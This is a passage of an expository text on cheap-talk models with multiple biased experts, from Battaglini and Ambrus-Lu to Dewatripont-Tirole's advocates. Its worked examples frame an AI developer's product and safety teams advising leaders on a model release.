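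At biases of 1/4, the open rule has one equilibrium in which the legislature learns nothing from the two experts and another in which it learns everything. The players, interests and procedure are the same in both, so choosing between them requires asking what a sensible person could believe when the experts contradict each other.

### What she has to believe when the reports conflict

The rule for opposing biases leads to strange conclusions. Suppose the product team recommends a release at 0.58 on the scale and the safety team recommends 0.50. The leaders conclude that the right answer is 0 and keep the model in house, although neither team suggested anything close to that. Since the leaders can't commit in advance, they must actually believe this conclusion when they receive the recommendations. Krehbiel (2001) replied to Krishna and Morgan in *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous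 Committee* that the signalling in their main result was distinctly less plausible than in earlier accounts.

Her beliefs could be less extreme, but not by much. Suppose the booster says 0.51 and the sceptic says 0.50, with biases of 1/12. To deter both possible lies, she has to choose an action of at most 0.343 or at least 0.667, so a gap of 0.01 between the reports must shift her action by about a sixth of the scale. Ambrus and Takahashi propose a test called *diagonal continuity*, which requires her conclusion to lie near both reports when they nearly agree. Full revelation by experts with opposing biases on a single question fails this test, although the rule of believing the lower of two like-biased reports passes it.

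Both rules fail Battaglini's own test. He supposes that each expert sees the true state with probability just below 1, and otherwise sees a random state without realizing it. Ambrus and Lu call this *replacement noise*. For example, a team might occasionally test the wrong version of the model and get a plausible result unrelated to the version under review.

However rare these errors are, honest experts will now sometimes contradict each other. The decision-maker can work out what a contradiction means, so her beliefs after one can no longer be chosen simply to support the equilibrium. Suppose each expert errs once in a hundred times, every wrong figure is equally likely, and both report what they see. If she hears 0.6 and 0.5, almost certainly just one expert is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so her best action is very nearly 0.55.

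That gives the experts a reason to lie. In state 0.5 the booster wants 0.583, and he can move the decision-maker almost exactly there by reporting 0.667. Two boosters would also exaggerate, because she has no reason to believe the lower report when it is as likely to be mistaken as the higher one. Gilligan and Krehbiel's simple belief is also hard to justify, because when fallible experts disagree, one of them is probably right, and she would be wrong to ignore both.

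Battaglini proved that, on a single question, no equilibrium in which both experts report exactly what they see survives such errors, whatever their biases and however long the scale. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives. He concluded that these equilibria rest on "ad hoc" beliefs and are a theoretical possibility that nobody should expect to observe. (He used this result to argue for studying decisions with several aspects, where he found an equilibrium that does survive.)

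The objection is serious for an AI developer. Safety tests give uncertain results, and two teams that assess the same model will rarely get the same figure, even if both are honest.

### How fallible experts can reveal almost everything

Battaglini's theorem rules out full revelation, but Ambrus and Lu showed that the experts can come as close to it as one likes if errors are rare enough and the range of states is large compared with the biases. In Ambrus and Lu's scheme, each expert reports one digit of a two-digit code for the state, and the decision maker needs both digits to read it.

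A small version divides the scale into nine equal stretches, which Ambrus and Lu call cells. Each cell has a two-digit label. The booster reports the first digit and the sceptic reports the second.

| Part of the scale | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 1‑1 | 2‑2 | 3‑3 |
| Middle third | 1‑2 | 2‑3 | 3‑1 |
| Top third | 1‑3 | 2‑1 | 3‑2 |

Suppose the state is 0.5, in the cell labelled 2‑3, and the biases are 1/20. If both experts are honest, the decision maker picks 0.5, the middle of that cell. The booster wants 0.55. If the sceptic honestly reports 3, the booster can only choose among the three cells that end in 3, whose midpoints are 0.278, 0.5 and 0.722. Of these, 0.5 is closest to what he wants, so he tells the truth. The sceptic wants 0.45 and can choose among the cells that begin with 2, whose midpoints are 0.167, 0.5 and 0.833, so he also tells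 the truth. Neither can make a small change in his own favour, because cells that share a digit are never next to each other.

Any two digits name a cell, so the experts can't contradict each other and the decision maker needs no special beliefs about contradictions. Rare errors therefore have little effect on the incentives. If each expert errs once in a hundred times, a report of 2‑3 still puts the probability that the state is in that cell at nearly 99 per cent, and she still picks 0.5. Each expert strictly preferred telling the truth when there were no errors, so he still prefers it when errors are rare.

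The code can have more digits if the biases are small. With n digits for each expert there are n² cells, and in the uniform-quadratic case honesty is in each expert's interest as long as both biases are below (n − 2)/(2n²). Biases of 1/20 allow up to seven digits, or 49 cells. If nobody errs, her loss is then about 0.00003, compared with 0.016 for a lone expert. Biases of 1/16 or more are too large for any number of digits, so the code would not work for the booster and sceptic of the earlier examples. On these assumptions, a range counts as "large" only if it is more than sixteen times the bias.

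Ambrus and Lu reconcile their result with Battaglini's by noting that the cells can become ever smaller as the range grows, but that there is no limiting equilibrium in which the cells have zero width. They also say the code does not correspond to any natural division of the question, and recommend it for cases where a decision-maker can propose a procedure to her experts. It would be an odd procedure for a release decision, because the leaders could learn nothing from a single digit. If one team made a mistake, the combined code would point to a distant part of the scale with no sign of the error, whereas two ordinary reports would disagree.

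Whether the scheme works also depends on the kind of error the experts make. Suppose both always see a figure slightly off from the truth, which is probably closer to how two test teams differ. The cells 2‑3 and 3‑1 meet at 0.556. If the booster sees 0.55 and the sceptic sees 0.56, they honestly report 2 and 1, and she picks 0.833. Experts who see a figure near a boundary will start to second-guess each other, and this can spread until the code stops working even far from the boundary.

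Ambrus and Lu offer two repairs. In one, an impartial mediator collects the reports and, if they could not both be honest, sends the decision-maker a random and possibly very distant figure. This works only if the scale has no ends. In the other, one expert first announces the cell boundaries, placing them so that the other's figure must fall in the same cell as his own. This works only for some kinds of bounded error. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, later set a stricter standard by requiring an equilibrium to hold across a broad class of beliefs about the experts' errors. Under this standard, the experts reveal only intervals, as a lone expert does, and can't approach full revelation however large the range. Even so, Lu finds that the decision-maker does well to consult experts whose biases are small and opposite.

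### Reporting together or in turn

Suppose again that neither expert errs and that everyone knows the biases. The table gives the decision-maker's expected loss when a booster and a sceptic have biases of equal size.

| Size of each bias | One expert alone | Together, contradictions ignored | In turn, one speech each (at most) | Together, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0 |
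| 1/5 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.025 | above 0 |

Simultaneous reports can work better than a single exchange because neither expert can adapt to the other's lie. When the experts speak in turn, the sceptic can slightly distort his report near the top of the scale, where the booster has no room to correct him. If they report at the same time, the booster gives the true figure without knowing of the lie, and the decision-maker responds to the contradiction in a way that leaves both experts worse off.

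If the decision maker disregards reports that contradict each other, as Gilligan and Krehbiel assume, she does better to hear the experts in turn. This is also simpler for her, because after simultaneous reports she may have to come up with a figure that neither expert mentioned. But neither arrangement works well when the experts make honest mistakes.

The choice of procedure matters even more when both experts are biased in the same direction. If two experts who both want a higher figure speak in turn, the decision maker learns no more than the less biased one would tell her alone. If they report at the same time and she believes the lower figure, she learns everything. This depends on keeping the experts apart. Battaglini points out that they could otherwise agree on a lie beforehand. If their biases are 1/40 and 1/9, for instance, they could both report 0.425 when the state is 0.4. The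 less biased expert would then get exactly what he wants, and the more biased one would be better off than with the truth and unable to push the figure any higher. Experts with opposing biases have no reason to make such an agreement, because any move away from the truth that helps one of them hurts the other.

Leaders who receive two written reports may average them. If they always do so, each team will exaggerate to pull the average its way. With biases of 1/12 and a state of 0.7, the product team reports 1 and the safety team reports 0.233, so the average is 0.617, the decision the safety team wants. Over all states, the leaders' expected loss is about 0.006, twice the loss when they ignore contradictions and less than a quarter of the loss with one team. This behavior isn't an equilibrium, because leaders who noticed the pattern would correct for it, and the teams would then change their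 reports.

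## Two experts and a decision with several aspects

When the United States House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, it had to weigh public health against jobs in the car industry. Battaglini recounts that environmentalists talked almost entirely about health, while the industry's lobbyists talked almost entirely about unemployment. The two lobbies wanted different things, but their preferences weren't opposites on a single scale.

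An AI developer's leaders also decide more than one thing at a time, such as how widely to release a model and how strict its safeguards should be. In the 2002 version of his article, Battaglini proved that two experts can usually tell a decision-maker everything about a decision with two or more aspects, however far their wishes are from hers.

In the simplest case, the product team wants wider access than the leaders would choose but agrees with them about safeguards. The safety team wants stricter safeguards than the leaders would choose but agrees with the leaders about access. The leaders can then ask the safety team how widely to release the model and the product team how strict to make the safeguards. Neither team can affect the aspect on which it is biased, so neither has a reason to lie. By the same logic, if each lobby in 1977 was biased only about its own subject, the House would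 have done better to ask the environmentalists about jobs and the car makers about health.

### Finding a question each team will answer honestly

Teams are usually biased about both aspects. Suppose the leaders measure access and safeguards in points, with no upper or lower limit for now. A bias is now a pair of numbers, or *vector*. The product team's bias is (2, −1), so it wants two more points of access and one fewer point of safeguards than is right. The safety team's is (−1, 2). If the right decision is (5, 4), the product team wants (7, 3) and the safety team wants (4, 6). Everyone's loss is the squared straight-line distance between the decision made and the one they want.

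The leaders look for a change that the product team would have no reason to exaggerate. Adding one point of access and two points of safeguards works because the team gains as much from the added access as it loses from the added safeguards. Geometrically, the direction (1, 2) is at right angles, or *orthogonal*, to the team's bias (2, −1), since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. For the safety team, the corresponding change is (2, 1), or two points of access and one of safeguards.

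Any decision is a sum of these two packages. If the right decision is (θ₁, θ₂), it contains

- (2θ₂ − θ₁)/3 packages of (1, 2), which the product team reports
- (2θ₁ − θ₂)/3 packages of (2, 1), which the safety team reports.

For (5, 4) the numbers are 1 and 2, and the leaders recover the decision as 1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (2, 1) = (5, 4). If the safety team honestly reports 2, the product team has these choices:

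| Product team's report | Leaders' decision | Distance from (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | (4.5, 3) | 2.50 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | (5.5, 5) | 2.50 |
| 2 | (6, 6) | 3.16 |

It does best by reporting the truth, and so does the safety team. If the safety team says 1 or 3 instead of 2, the decision becomes (3, 3) or (7, 5), both further from (4, 6) than (5, 4) is.

Each team's honesty depends on the other's. The safety team's report confines the decision to a line that runs through the right decision in the direction (1, 2), so the product team can only choose a point on that line. On its own, the product team would lie about how far to go in the direction (2, −1), but the safety team's report already determines that.

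### Why direction matters and size doesn't

The product team's ideal is displaced from the truth at right angles to the line on which the team must choose. By Pythagoras's theorem, its loss is therefore the squared length of its bias, which is the same whatever it reports, plus the squared distance between the decision and the truth. If its bias were (20, −10), it would want (25, −6) and would be much unhappier with (5, 4), but reporting 1 would still be its best choice. When a decision has only one aspect, an expert with a large enough bias tells the decision-maker nothing.

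Battaglini used this result to argue against what Krehbiel had called the *outlier principle*, which holds that the more extreme a committee's preferences are, the less a legislature learns from it. Krehbiel had found a significant ideological bias in a third of the congressional committees he studied. Battaglini argued that such committees could still be informative if their members' biases pointed in different directions.

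The leaders do need to know those directions. Suppose they believe the product team's bias is (2, −1) when it is really (2, −0.5). The team will overstate its number of packages by 0.2, which moves the decision by 0.2 points on access and 0.4 on safeguards. If the bias were ten times as large, the same mistake about its direction would move the decision ten times as far. So the leaders can ignore the size of a bias only if they have its direction right.

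The two bias vectors must also be *linearly independent*, which means that neither is a multiple of the other. If the safety team's bias were (−2, 1), exactly opposite to the product team's, both teams would be honest about the same package, (1, 2). The leaders would have no reliable answer about how far to go in the direction (2, −1), so they would be back to a single question with opposing biases. The same problem arises if the teams' biases are (2, −1) and (4, −2), but the leaders can then solve it by believing whichever report is less favourable to both teams.

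Battaglini's theorem holds even if the bias vectors are only slightly out of parallel, but relying on this is optimistic if the teams can make honest mistakes. Changing the safety team's bias from (−2, 1) to (−2, 1.1) makes the vectors independent, but the leaders must then find the decision where two almost parallel lines cross. If an error in one report shifts its line by a tenth of a point, the crossing moves by more than 2.5 points, compared with 0.17 under the original biases.

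### Mistakes, private deals and the order of speaking

As with the two-digit code, any two reports identify a decision, so the teams can't contradict each other as long as the scales have no ends. Each team also strictly prefers to report the truth. Battaglini concluded that this equilibrium still holds under the rare random errors that rule out honest reporting on a single question.

Honest reporting also withstands private deals, at least when losses are squared distances. Both teams would prefer (5.5, 4.5) to (5, 4), and they could get it if each agreed to overstate its number by a sixth. But if the safety team kept to this deal, the product team would do better to report 0.87 than the agreed 1.17. The decision would then be (5.2, 3.9), which is worse for the safety team than if both had reported honestly. Battaglini proved that honest reports are the only ones that neither team would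 want to depart from.

However, the teams must generally report without hearing each other. If the safety team spoke first and the product team heard it, the safety team would say 0.67 instead of 2, knowing that the product team would respond with 2.07 instead of 1. The decision would be (3.4, 4.8), much closer to what the safety team wants. Battaglini showed that experts who speak in turn will still reveal everything if their biases are at right angles, as (2, −1) and (1, 2) are.

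The leaders accept every figure from both teams but still control the decision, because they chose the questions so that each team's best answer is the one the leaders need.

### When the scales have ends

Safeguards can't be stricter than the strictest available, and a company can't restrict access to a model any further once no one has it. Ambrus and Takahashi showed that limits like these bring back much of the difficulty of decisions with only one aspect. In one of their examples, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst's report determines education spending and the other's determines military spending, but the two amounts can add up to more than the budget.

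Suppose both scales in the release decision run from 0 to 10 and the right decision is (5, 10). The safety team honestly reports 0 packages, and the product team should report 5. If the product team reports 7 instead, the reports point to (7, 14), which is off the scale. Leaders who take the nearest available decision will choose (7, 10). The product team then gets two more points of access without the extra safeguards that should come with them, and the result is closer to its ideal of (7, 9) than the right decision is.

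As on a single scale, the leaders need a response to conflicting reports that rewards neither possible liar, but the decisions that would reward a lie now fill a circle instead of a range. When the right decision is θ, an expert with bias x would prefer any decision inside the circle that is centred on θ + x and passes through θ. If the first expert's report fits the state θ and the second's fits θ′, the leaders' decision must fall outside the first expert's circle for θ′ and the second expert's circle for θ. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that full revelation is possible if and only if, for every pair of states, some available decision is outside both circles.

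What this means depends on the shape of the set of possible states:

| Possible states | When full revelation is possible |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | always |
| Any shape | if the lengths of the two biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between two states |
| A disc of radius 1 | only if the biases point the same way or neither is longer than 1 |
| A square with sides of 1 | always, if the biases never differ in sign on either aspect; never, if they do and one expert's bias exceeds ½ on both aspects |

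The size of the biases matters again when the scales have ends. Biases of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) on scales from 0 to 10 have lengths that add up to 4.5, which is less than half the diagonal of the square (7.1), so the teams can reveal everything. If both biases were six times as large, the teams could not.

Full revelation is possible with arbitrarily large biases only if one state is furthest from what both experts want. On a square, (0, 0) is such a state for two experts who both want more access and more safeguards, and the decision-maker can choose it whenever their reports disagree. A set with a smooth edge has no such corner, so the biases must point in exactly the same direction. Where large biases rule out full revelation in one round of reports, further rounds don't restore it if the biases are large enough. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) proves that, with restricted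 decisions, if any fully revealing equilibrium exists, one exists that is robust to uncertainty about the biases.

In these results, the leaders may believe anything after a contradiction. Ambrus and Takahashi also studied diagonal continuity, their requirement that nearly matching reports lead to a decision near both. Suppose the right decision is (0, 10), with no access and the strictest safeguards. The product team prefers every other nearby decision. To keep it honest, the leaders must respond to any contradiction by choosing either (0, 10) or a decision at least two points away. But if they choose (0, 10), the safety team will report (0, 10) when the right decision is (0, 9.9). So a disagreement of a tenth of a point has to move the decision by at least two points.

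Smaller biases shorten this jump but don't remove it. If the set of states is a square, no fully revealing equilibrium meets the requirement when one expert is biased on both aspects and the other's bias has the opposite sign on at least one of them. If the set is two-dimensional with a smooth edge, a fully revealing equilibrium can meet the requirement only if the two biases point in exactly the same direction.

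The experts can still convey some information. Unless their biases are exactly opposite, there is some direction in which both want to go too far. For biases of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), that direction is (1, 1), meaning more of both aspects. Ambrus and Takahashi built an equilibrium in which the experts report on a region around the average state and the decision-maker believes whichever report is less favourable to both experts. This equilibrium meets the continuity requirement and leaves her strictly better off than with no advice, however large the biases are. It requires that the average state not be at the edge of the set of possible states and that states near the average be reasonably likely. They left open whether any informative equilibrium meets the continuity requirement when the biases are exactly opposite.

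### When one answer gives away another

Even when the scales have no endpoints, information about one aspect often carries information about another. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) showed how this restricts what experts can communicate.

Suppose the leaders hear only the product team, which wants b points too much access but agrees with them about safeguards. They may not be able to trust it even about safeguards, because its report on safeguards also affects how much access they allow. A riskier model needs both stricter safeguards and narrower access. Say the leaders expect the right access to be 5 when the right level of safeguards is 5, and half a point lower for each additional point of safeguards. If the team honestly reports that safeguards should be 8, the leaders will set access at 3.5.

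The team can now get more access by playing down the need for safeguards. If the leaders believe its report, it does best to understate the figure by 0.4b, where b is its bias. With a bias of 2 it reports 7.2 instead of 8, and with a bias of 20 it reports 0. A team with a large enough bias reports 0 whatever the truth is, so the leaders learn nothing from the report, even about the aspect everyone agrees on.

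The general condition concerns how the decision-maker's expectation on the disputed dimension changes as she learns the state on the agreed one. This expectation, plotted as a curve, may cross its overall average once or several times. In the *Supplement* to their article, Levy and Razin (2007) proved that if it crosses k times, a lone expert with a large enough bias can bring about at most k different decisions, apart from some that occur with negligible probability. In the example, the curve is a straight line that crosses once, so only one decision is possible and no information passes.

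If the curve is flat, the expert can report freely on the agreed dimension. Suppose each aspect runs from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and an expert wants too much of both to the same degree. He can then truthfully report the difference between the two right levels, because it doesn't change the sum the decision-maker expects. This halves her expected loss, from 0.167 to 0.083, however large his bias is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, found more general conditions under which a lone expert can credibly rank several issues. But Levy and Razin showed in an earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, that in the same example an expert who cares even slightly more about one aspect than the other conveys nothing once his bias is large enough.

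Two perfectly informed experts avoid the problem. If the safety team has already told the leaders exactly how wide access should be, the product team's report on safeguards can't change their minds about it. Levy and Razin point out that this depends on both experts knowing exactly the same thing. Suppose the safety team sometimes gets access wrong, so the leaders give 90 per cent of the weight to its figure and 10 per cent to what they infer from the safeguards report. The product team would then gain by understating safeguards by about a twentieth of its bias, which is 0.1 points for a bias of 2 and 1 point for a bias of 20.

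Theorists have reached different conclusions about how much damage such errors do. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), who test the construction in the laboratory in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, note that Battaglini found in 2004 that full revelation survives noisy observation, while Levy and Razin found that it does not. The two analyses assume different information. Battaglini assumes that every point on an unlimited plane is equally likely, so learning the right level of one aspect gives no hint about the other. This assumption is hard to believe for access and safeguards, since whatever makes a model dangerous is a reason both to restrict it and to guard it more closely.

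## Experts who know only part of the truth, hide their motives or must do research

Most of the models so far assume that both experts know the state, that everyone knows the experts' biases, and that finding the facts takes no effort. A developer's teams are unlikely to meet any of these conditions. Each team runs its own tests and gets uncertain results. The developer's leaders know which way each team leans but not how far. Somebody has to spend weeks investigating before there is anything to report.

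### Two experts with different evidence

*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) studies a legislature that refers a bill to two committees, each with its own policy preferences and only partial knowledge of the truth. Battaggion and Karakoç (2022) adapt his model in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*. In their version, the true state, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each expert sees one signal, "high" or "low". The chance of "high" equals θ, so if θ is 0.7, an expert sees "high" seven times in ten. When the signals are independent, two honest experts will often disagree.

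With one honest report, the decision-maker picks 1/3 or 2/3, and her expected loss is 1/18, about 0.056. With two, she picks 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and her expected loss falls to 1/24, about 0.042. This improvement comes entirely from pooling different information and would be the same if the experts had no biases.

Biased experts will report honestly if their biases are small. Suppose the booster sees "low" and expects the other expert to be honest. Saying "high" instead raises the action by 1/4, whatever the other expert reports. The booster wants the action to be higher than the honest one by b, so the lie helps him only if b is more than half of that increase, or 1/8. Each expert therefore tells the truth as long as his bias is no larger than 1/8, and the limit is the same if they speak in turn.

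The direction of the bias does not matter here, which reverses one of Krishna and Morgan's conclusions. In their model, a second expert with a stronger bias in the same direction was worthless. In this one, if both biases are below 1/8, the decision-maker gets two honest signals and gains as much as she would from an opposed pair. An expert with the opposite bias can also no longer object to a false "high", because for all he knows the other expert really saw a high signal.

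A second adviser can even do damage. A lone expert moves the action by 1/3, so he stays honest up to a bias of 1/6. An expert with a bias of 0.15 is thus honest alone but not alongside another honest expert, because each report now moves the action less and a lie is less likely to overshoot. With n honest experts, one report moves the action by 1/(n + 2), and the limits tighten as follows:

| Number of honest experts | Largest bias each can have | Expected loss |
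|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

Eight experts with biases of 1/20 and one signal each are about as useful as a single expert with the same bias who knows the state exactly. If a ninth were added, the experts would no longer all report their signals truthfully.

Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, found the same trade-off between how truthful each expert is and how many signals the decision-maker can combine. His summary is more cautious than Lai and colleagues' account of his 2004 work. Full revelation is never possible in his model, although the decision-maker can get close when the experts' signals are very precise. He also showed that the inefficiency shrinks to zero as the number of experts grows, so the hard limit in the table comes from the model with yes-or-no signals.

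Pooling helps less when the experts share their sources. Let k be the probability that both signals come from the same source. The loss with two honest experts is then (1 + k)/(12(2 + k)), and each expert reports honestly only if its bias is at most 1/(4(2 + k)). If k is one half, the loss is 0.050 and the bias limit is 0.10. If product and safety teams relied on the same test suite, the leaders would learn less from the second team and have more reason to doubt both.

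### Dropping the loyal adviser

Leaders often have to choose between an adviser who shares their aims and one who knows more. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) found that as the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, a leader may first dismiss the loyal adviser and later switch back to him.

A small example shows how this can happen. The informed adviser knows which half of the scale the state is in, and the loyal adviser has a single noisy signal of the kind just described. Alone, the informed adviser moves the action between 1/4 and 3/4, so he is honest up to a bias of 1/4. If the loyal adviser also reports, the informed one moves the action by only 4/9 and is honest only up to 2/9. The leader's best choice is therefore:

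| Bias of the informed adviser | Whom to consult | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.222 | both | 0.019 |
| 0.222 to 0.25 | the informed adviser alone | 0.021 |
| above 0.25 | the loyal adviser alone | 0.056 |

In the middle row, keeping the loyal adviser would silence the informed one and raise the loss to 0.056.

### Whether opposition still helps

Yes-or-no signals are an extreme case because two experts can never disagree by enough to look suspicious. When experts see figures with small errors instead, a large gap between their reports can look suspicious. Glynia's *Essays on Information Economics* (2022) uses this to repair Krishna and Morgan's self-serving test, in which the decision-maker ignores any correction that the second expert would want even if the first had reported honestly.

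Glynia's decision-maker ignores a wider range of corrections, to allow for the largest gap that honest errors could create between the two experts. The first expert then reveals his signal over part of the scale because he fears a correction too large for the decision-maker to ignore. This works only if the experts have opposing biases and everyone knows how large the errors can be. How much the decision-maker learns depends mainly on how much the first expert knows. If the first expert knows the state exactly, a poorly informed second expert deters him from misreporting as well as a perfectly informed one would.

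A decision-maker may benefit from experts' opposing biases without benefiting from pooling their information, or the reverse. For example, two teams with independent tests and small biases are worth consulting even if they are biased in the same direction.

### One joint report or two separate ones

Leaders who want to combine experts' different evidence could ask them to talk first and submit a single report. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2019), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, compared this with separate reports. The experts in their model have no stake in the decision and care only about looking competent once the truth is known.

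Suppose the leaders can release the model widely, withhold it, or choose a limited release. If a wide release is right, it is worth 1 and withholding the model is worth 0, and these values are reversed if a wide release is wrong. A limited release is worth 0.7 in either case. Two reviewers each run a test that is correct 70 per cent of the time.

A reviewer who reports separately wants to name the option he thinks is more likely to be right. If the leaders start with a 60 per cent belief that a wide release is right, a bad test result outweighs that belief and he reports honestly. If they start at 75 per cent, even a reviewer with a bad result thinks a wide release is probably right. He wants to say so whatever his result, so his report carries no information.

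Reviewers who talk first can combine two bad results, which together outweigh the 75 per cent, and they will report them. But they never admit to a split. One good and one bad result leave them where they started, and disclosing the split would tell the leaders that one of the two was wrong. They back the favourite instead, so the leaders learn only whether both tests were bad. With these figures, the average value of the leaders' decision is:

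| Initial chance that a wide release is right | Separate reports | Joint report |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 75 per cent | 0.750 | 0.816 |

Separate reports do better in the first row only because a limited release is an option. Leaders who hear of a split choose it, while leaders with a joint report don't know about the split and release widely. If the limited release were worth less than 0.6, leaders who hear of a split would also release widely, and the two procedures would be equally good.

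In a 2023 version of the article, Catonini and colleagues give the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a famous failure of joint reporting. Some experts thought the shuttle was not ready, but the joint recommendation that it was fit to fly hid their view. Joint reports work better as the number of experts grows, however, because a large enough group learns the truth from its own discussion.

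These reviewers tell each other the truth because neither gains from misleading the other. A product team and a safety team couldn't count on this, so the result doesn't carry over to a report they negotiate. But sharing evidence can help when biased experts all lean the same way. Catonini and colleagues describe Asher Wolinsky's 2002 model, in which each expert, asked alone, hides evidence for an action the group is reluctant to take. Small groups that pool their evidence will recommend the action when they find a lot in its favour.

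### Advisers whose bias nobody can see

The leaders can also be unsure what an expert wants. In the earlier case of a single expert with one noisy signal, suppose there is a four-in-five chance that he is mildly biased and honest. Otherwise he is strongly biased and says "high" whatever he sees.

When the decision-maker hears "low", she knows it is honest and picks 1/3. When she hears "high", she has to allow for the chance that the expert is strongly biased, so she picks 0.61 instead of 0.67. Her expected loss is 0.065, compared with 0.061 if she could tell the two kinds of expert apart. The mild expert's "high" also moves her action less, so exaggerating is less likely to overshoot what he wants. The largest bias at which he tells the truth therefore falls from 0.167 to 0.139.

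Impartial experts may distort their advice too. Chung and Harbaugh predict that when listeners are unsure of an expert's bias, an unbiased expert will push the action opposite to the one the suspected bias would favor, to be more persuasive. A reviewer who fears the leaders will take him for an ally of the product team might recommend a delay he doesn't believe in.

Li found that two experts with private biases did better than one. But Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, found that when experts are only partially informed, a decision-maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may do better with one. Battaggion and Karakoç add that shared sources are a drawback when the experts are honest but can be useful when extreme bias is likely. If two experts probably saw the same evidence and one says "low" while the other says "high", the decision-maker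 has good reason to suspect the one who says "high".

Uncertainty about the size of a bias can also be nearly harmless. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) give an example in which an expert knows the state exactly and has an upward bias of either 1/6 or 1/5. The decision-maker's loss is about 0.056 whether or not she knows which bias the expert has. Leaders who know that the product team wants too wide a release, and roughly by how much, may therefore lose little by not knowing the exact figure.

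### Asking advisers to declare their bias

A decision maker can ask experts about their hidden motives. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' model, the experts are all biased in the same direction, some more strongly than others. They declare their bias before they learn the state, and this declaration is cheap talk, like everything else they say.

A lone expert never makes an honest declaration of bias that matters. Mildly and strongly biased experts both want the decision-maker to think they are mild, because she then discounts their advice less. She could reward an expert for admitting strong bias by listening more closely afterwards, using more intervals. But any reward large enough to make a strongly biased expert confess would also tempt a mild one to confess falsely. Both kinds will declare their bias honestly only if she ignores the advice that follows.

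Two experts can declare their biases honestly if only one of them gets the job and losing it is unpleasant enough. In one example, each expert's bias is again either 1/6 (mild) or 1/5 (strong). If the declarations match, the decision-maker picks an expert at random and listens to him. If they differ, she hires the one who declared the milder bias and ignores what he says. A strongly biased expert who pretends to be mild therefore wins the job against an honest, strongly biased rival, but has no influence. Honest declarations are an equilibrium when between 61 and 81 per cent of experts are strongly biased.

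The decision maker's loss is high because she throws away the advice whenever the declarations differ. If 70 per cent of experts are strongly biased, she loses 0.069, compared with 0.057 if she had never asked.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a second example in which asking experts to declare their biases is supposed to help the decision-maker. The biases are 0.072 and 0.2, and between 7 and 9 per cent of experts are strongly biased. When the experts' declarations differ, a public lottery gives the job to the strongly biased one 65 per cent of the time. The comparison assumes that an expert who declares nothing can send at most two distinct messages. By the draft's formula, this is guaranteed only if at least about 12 per cent of experts are strongly biased. At 8 per cent, an equilibrium with three messages exists, and its loss of 0.0261 is slightly below the 0.0269 with declarations.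 The model therefore shows that competition can make experts admit their biases, but it does not yet show that the decision-maker benefits.

### Paying people to look

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that the need to find evidence before reporting it is a reason to hire two people with opposite causes, even if one impartial investigator could do all the work.

Suppose a developer offers a model to vetted customers only. One line of research might find a strong reason to widen access, and another might find a strong reason to withdraw the model. Each takes the researcher 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If just one succeeds, the leaders act on its finding. If both succeed or neither does, they change nothing. The leaders see whatever the research finds but can't observe effort, so they pay a fee that depends on the decision.

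If one investigator earns the fee whenever the leaders change course, he is paid 40 per cent of the time if he pursues one line, but only 48 per cent if he pursues both, because two findings cancel each other out. The second line costs him 1 and adds 8 percentage points to his chance of payment, so he won't pursue it for a fee below 12.5. At that fee, the leaders pay 6 on average for work that costs 2. If each line succeeded half the time or more, no fee would be enough, because pursuing the second line wouldn't raise his chance of payment and could lower it. An investigator who works on one line at a time will stop as soon as he finds something.

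The leaders can instead split the work between two advocates, paying one if they widen access and the other if they withdraw the model. Each wins when his own research succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time if both search. A fee of about 4.2 for winning covers each advocate's effort, and the leaders pay 2 on average in total. Neither advocate has a reason to withhold a finding that weakens the other's case, because revealing it never costs him his own fee.

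The argument assumes that pay depends on the decision. If the leaders could instead pay 2.5 for each finding, one investigator would pursue both lines at an average cost of 2, and the leaders would not need advocates. But paying for findings requires someone to judge the quality of each one, which is often harder than observing the decision. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided, and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially as opposing advocates. A product team whose bonuses depend on launches works under something like Dewatripont and Tirole's contract, and would have little reason to look for evidence that could stop a launch.

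### When a rival weakens the incentive to search

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about adding an expert. The experts in their model care about the outcome and receive no fees. Each wants to push the decision-maker's belief as far as possible in his own direction, whatever the truth. Finding evidence takes effort, and an expert can hide it but not forge it.

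Suppose the right action is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a successful search reveals which. The booster shows evidence for 1 and hides evidence for 0. If the decision-maker expects his searches to succeed half the time, she lowers her estimate from 1/2 to 1/3 when he shows nothing, because he may be hiding evidence for 0. Evidence for 1 would raise her estimate to 1, so finding it gains him 2/3.

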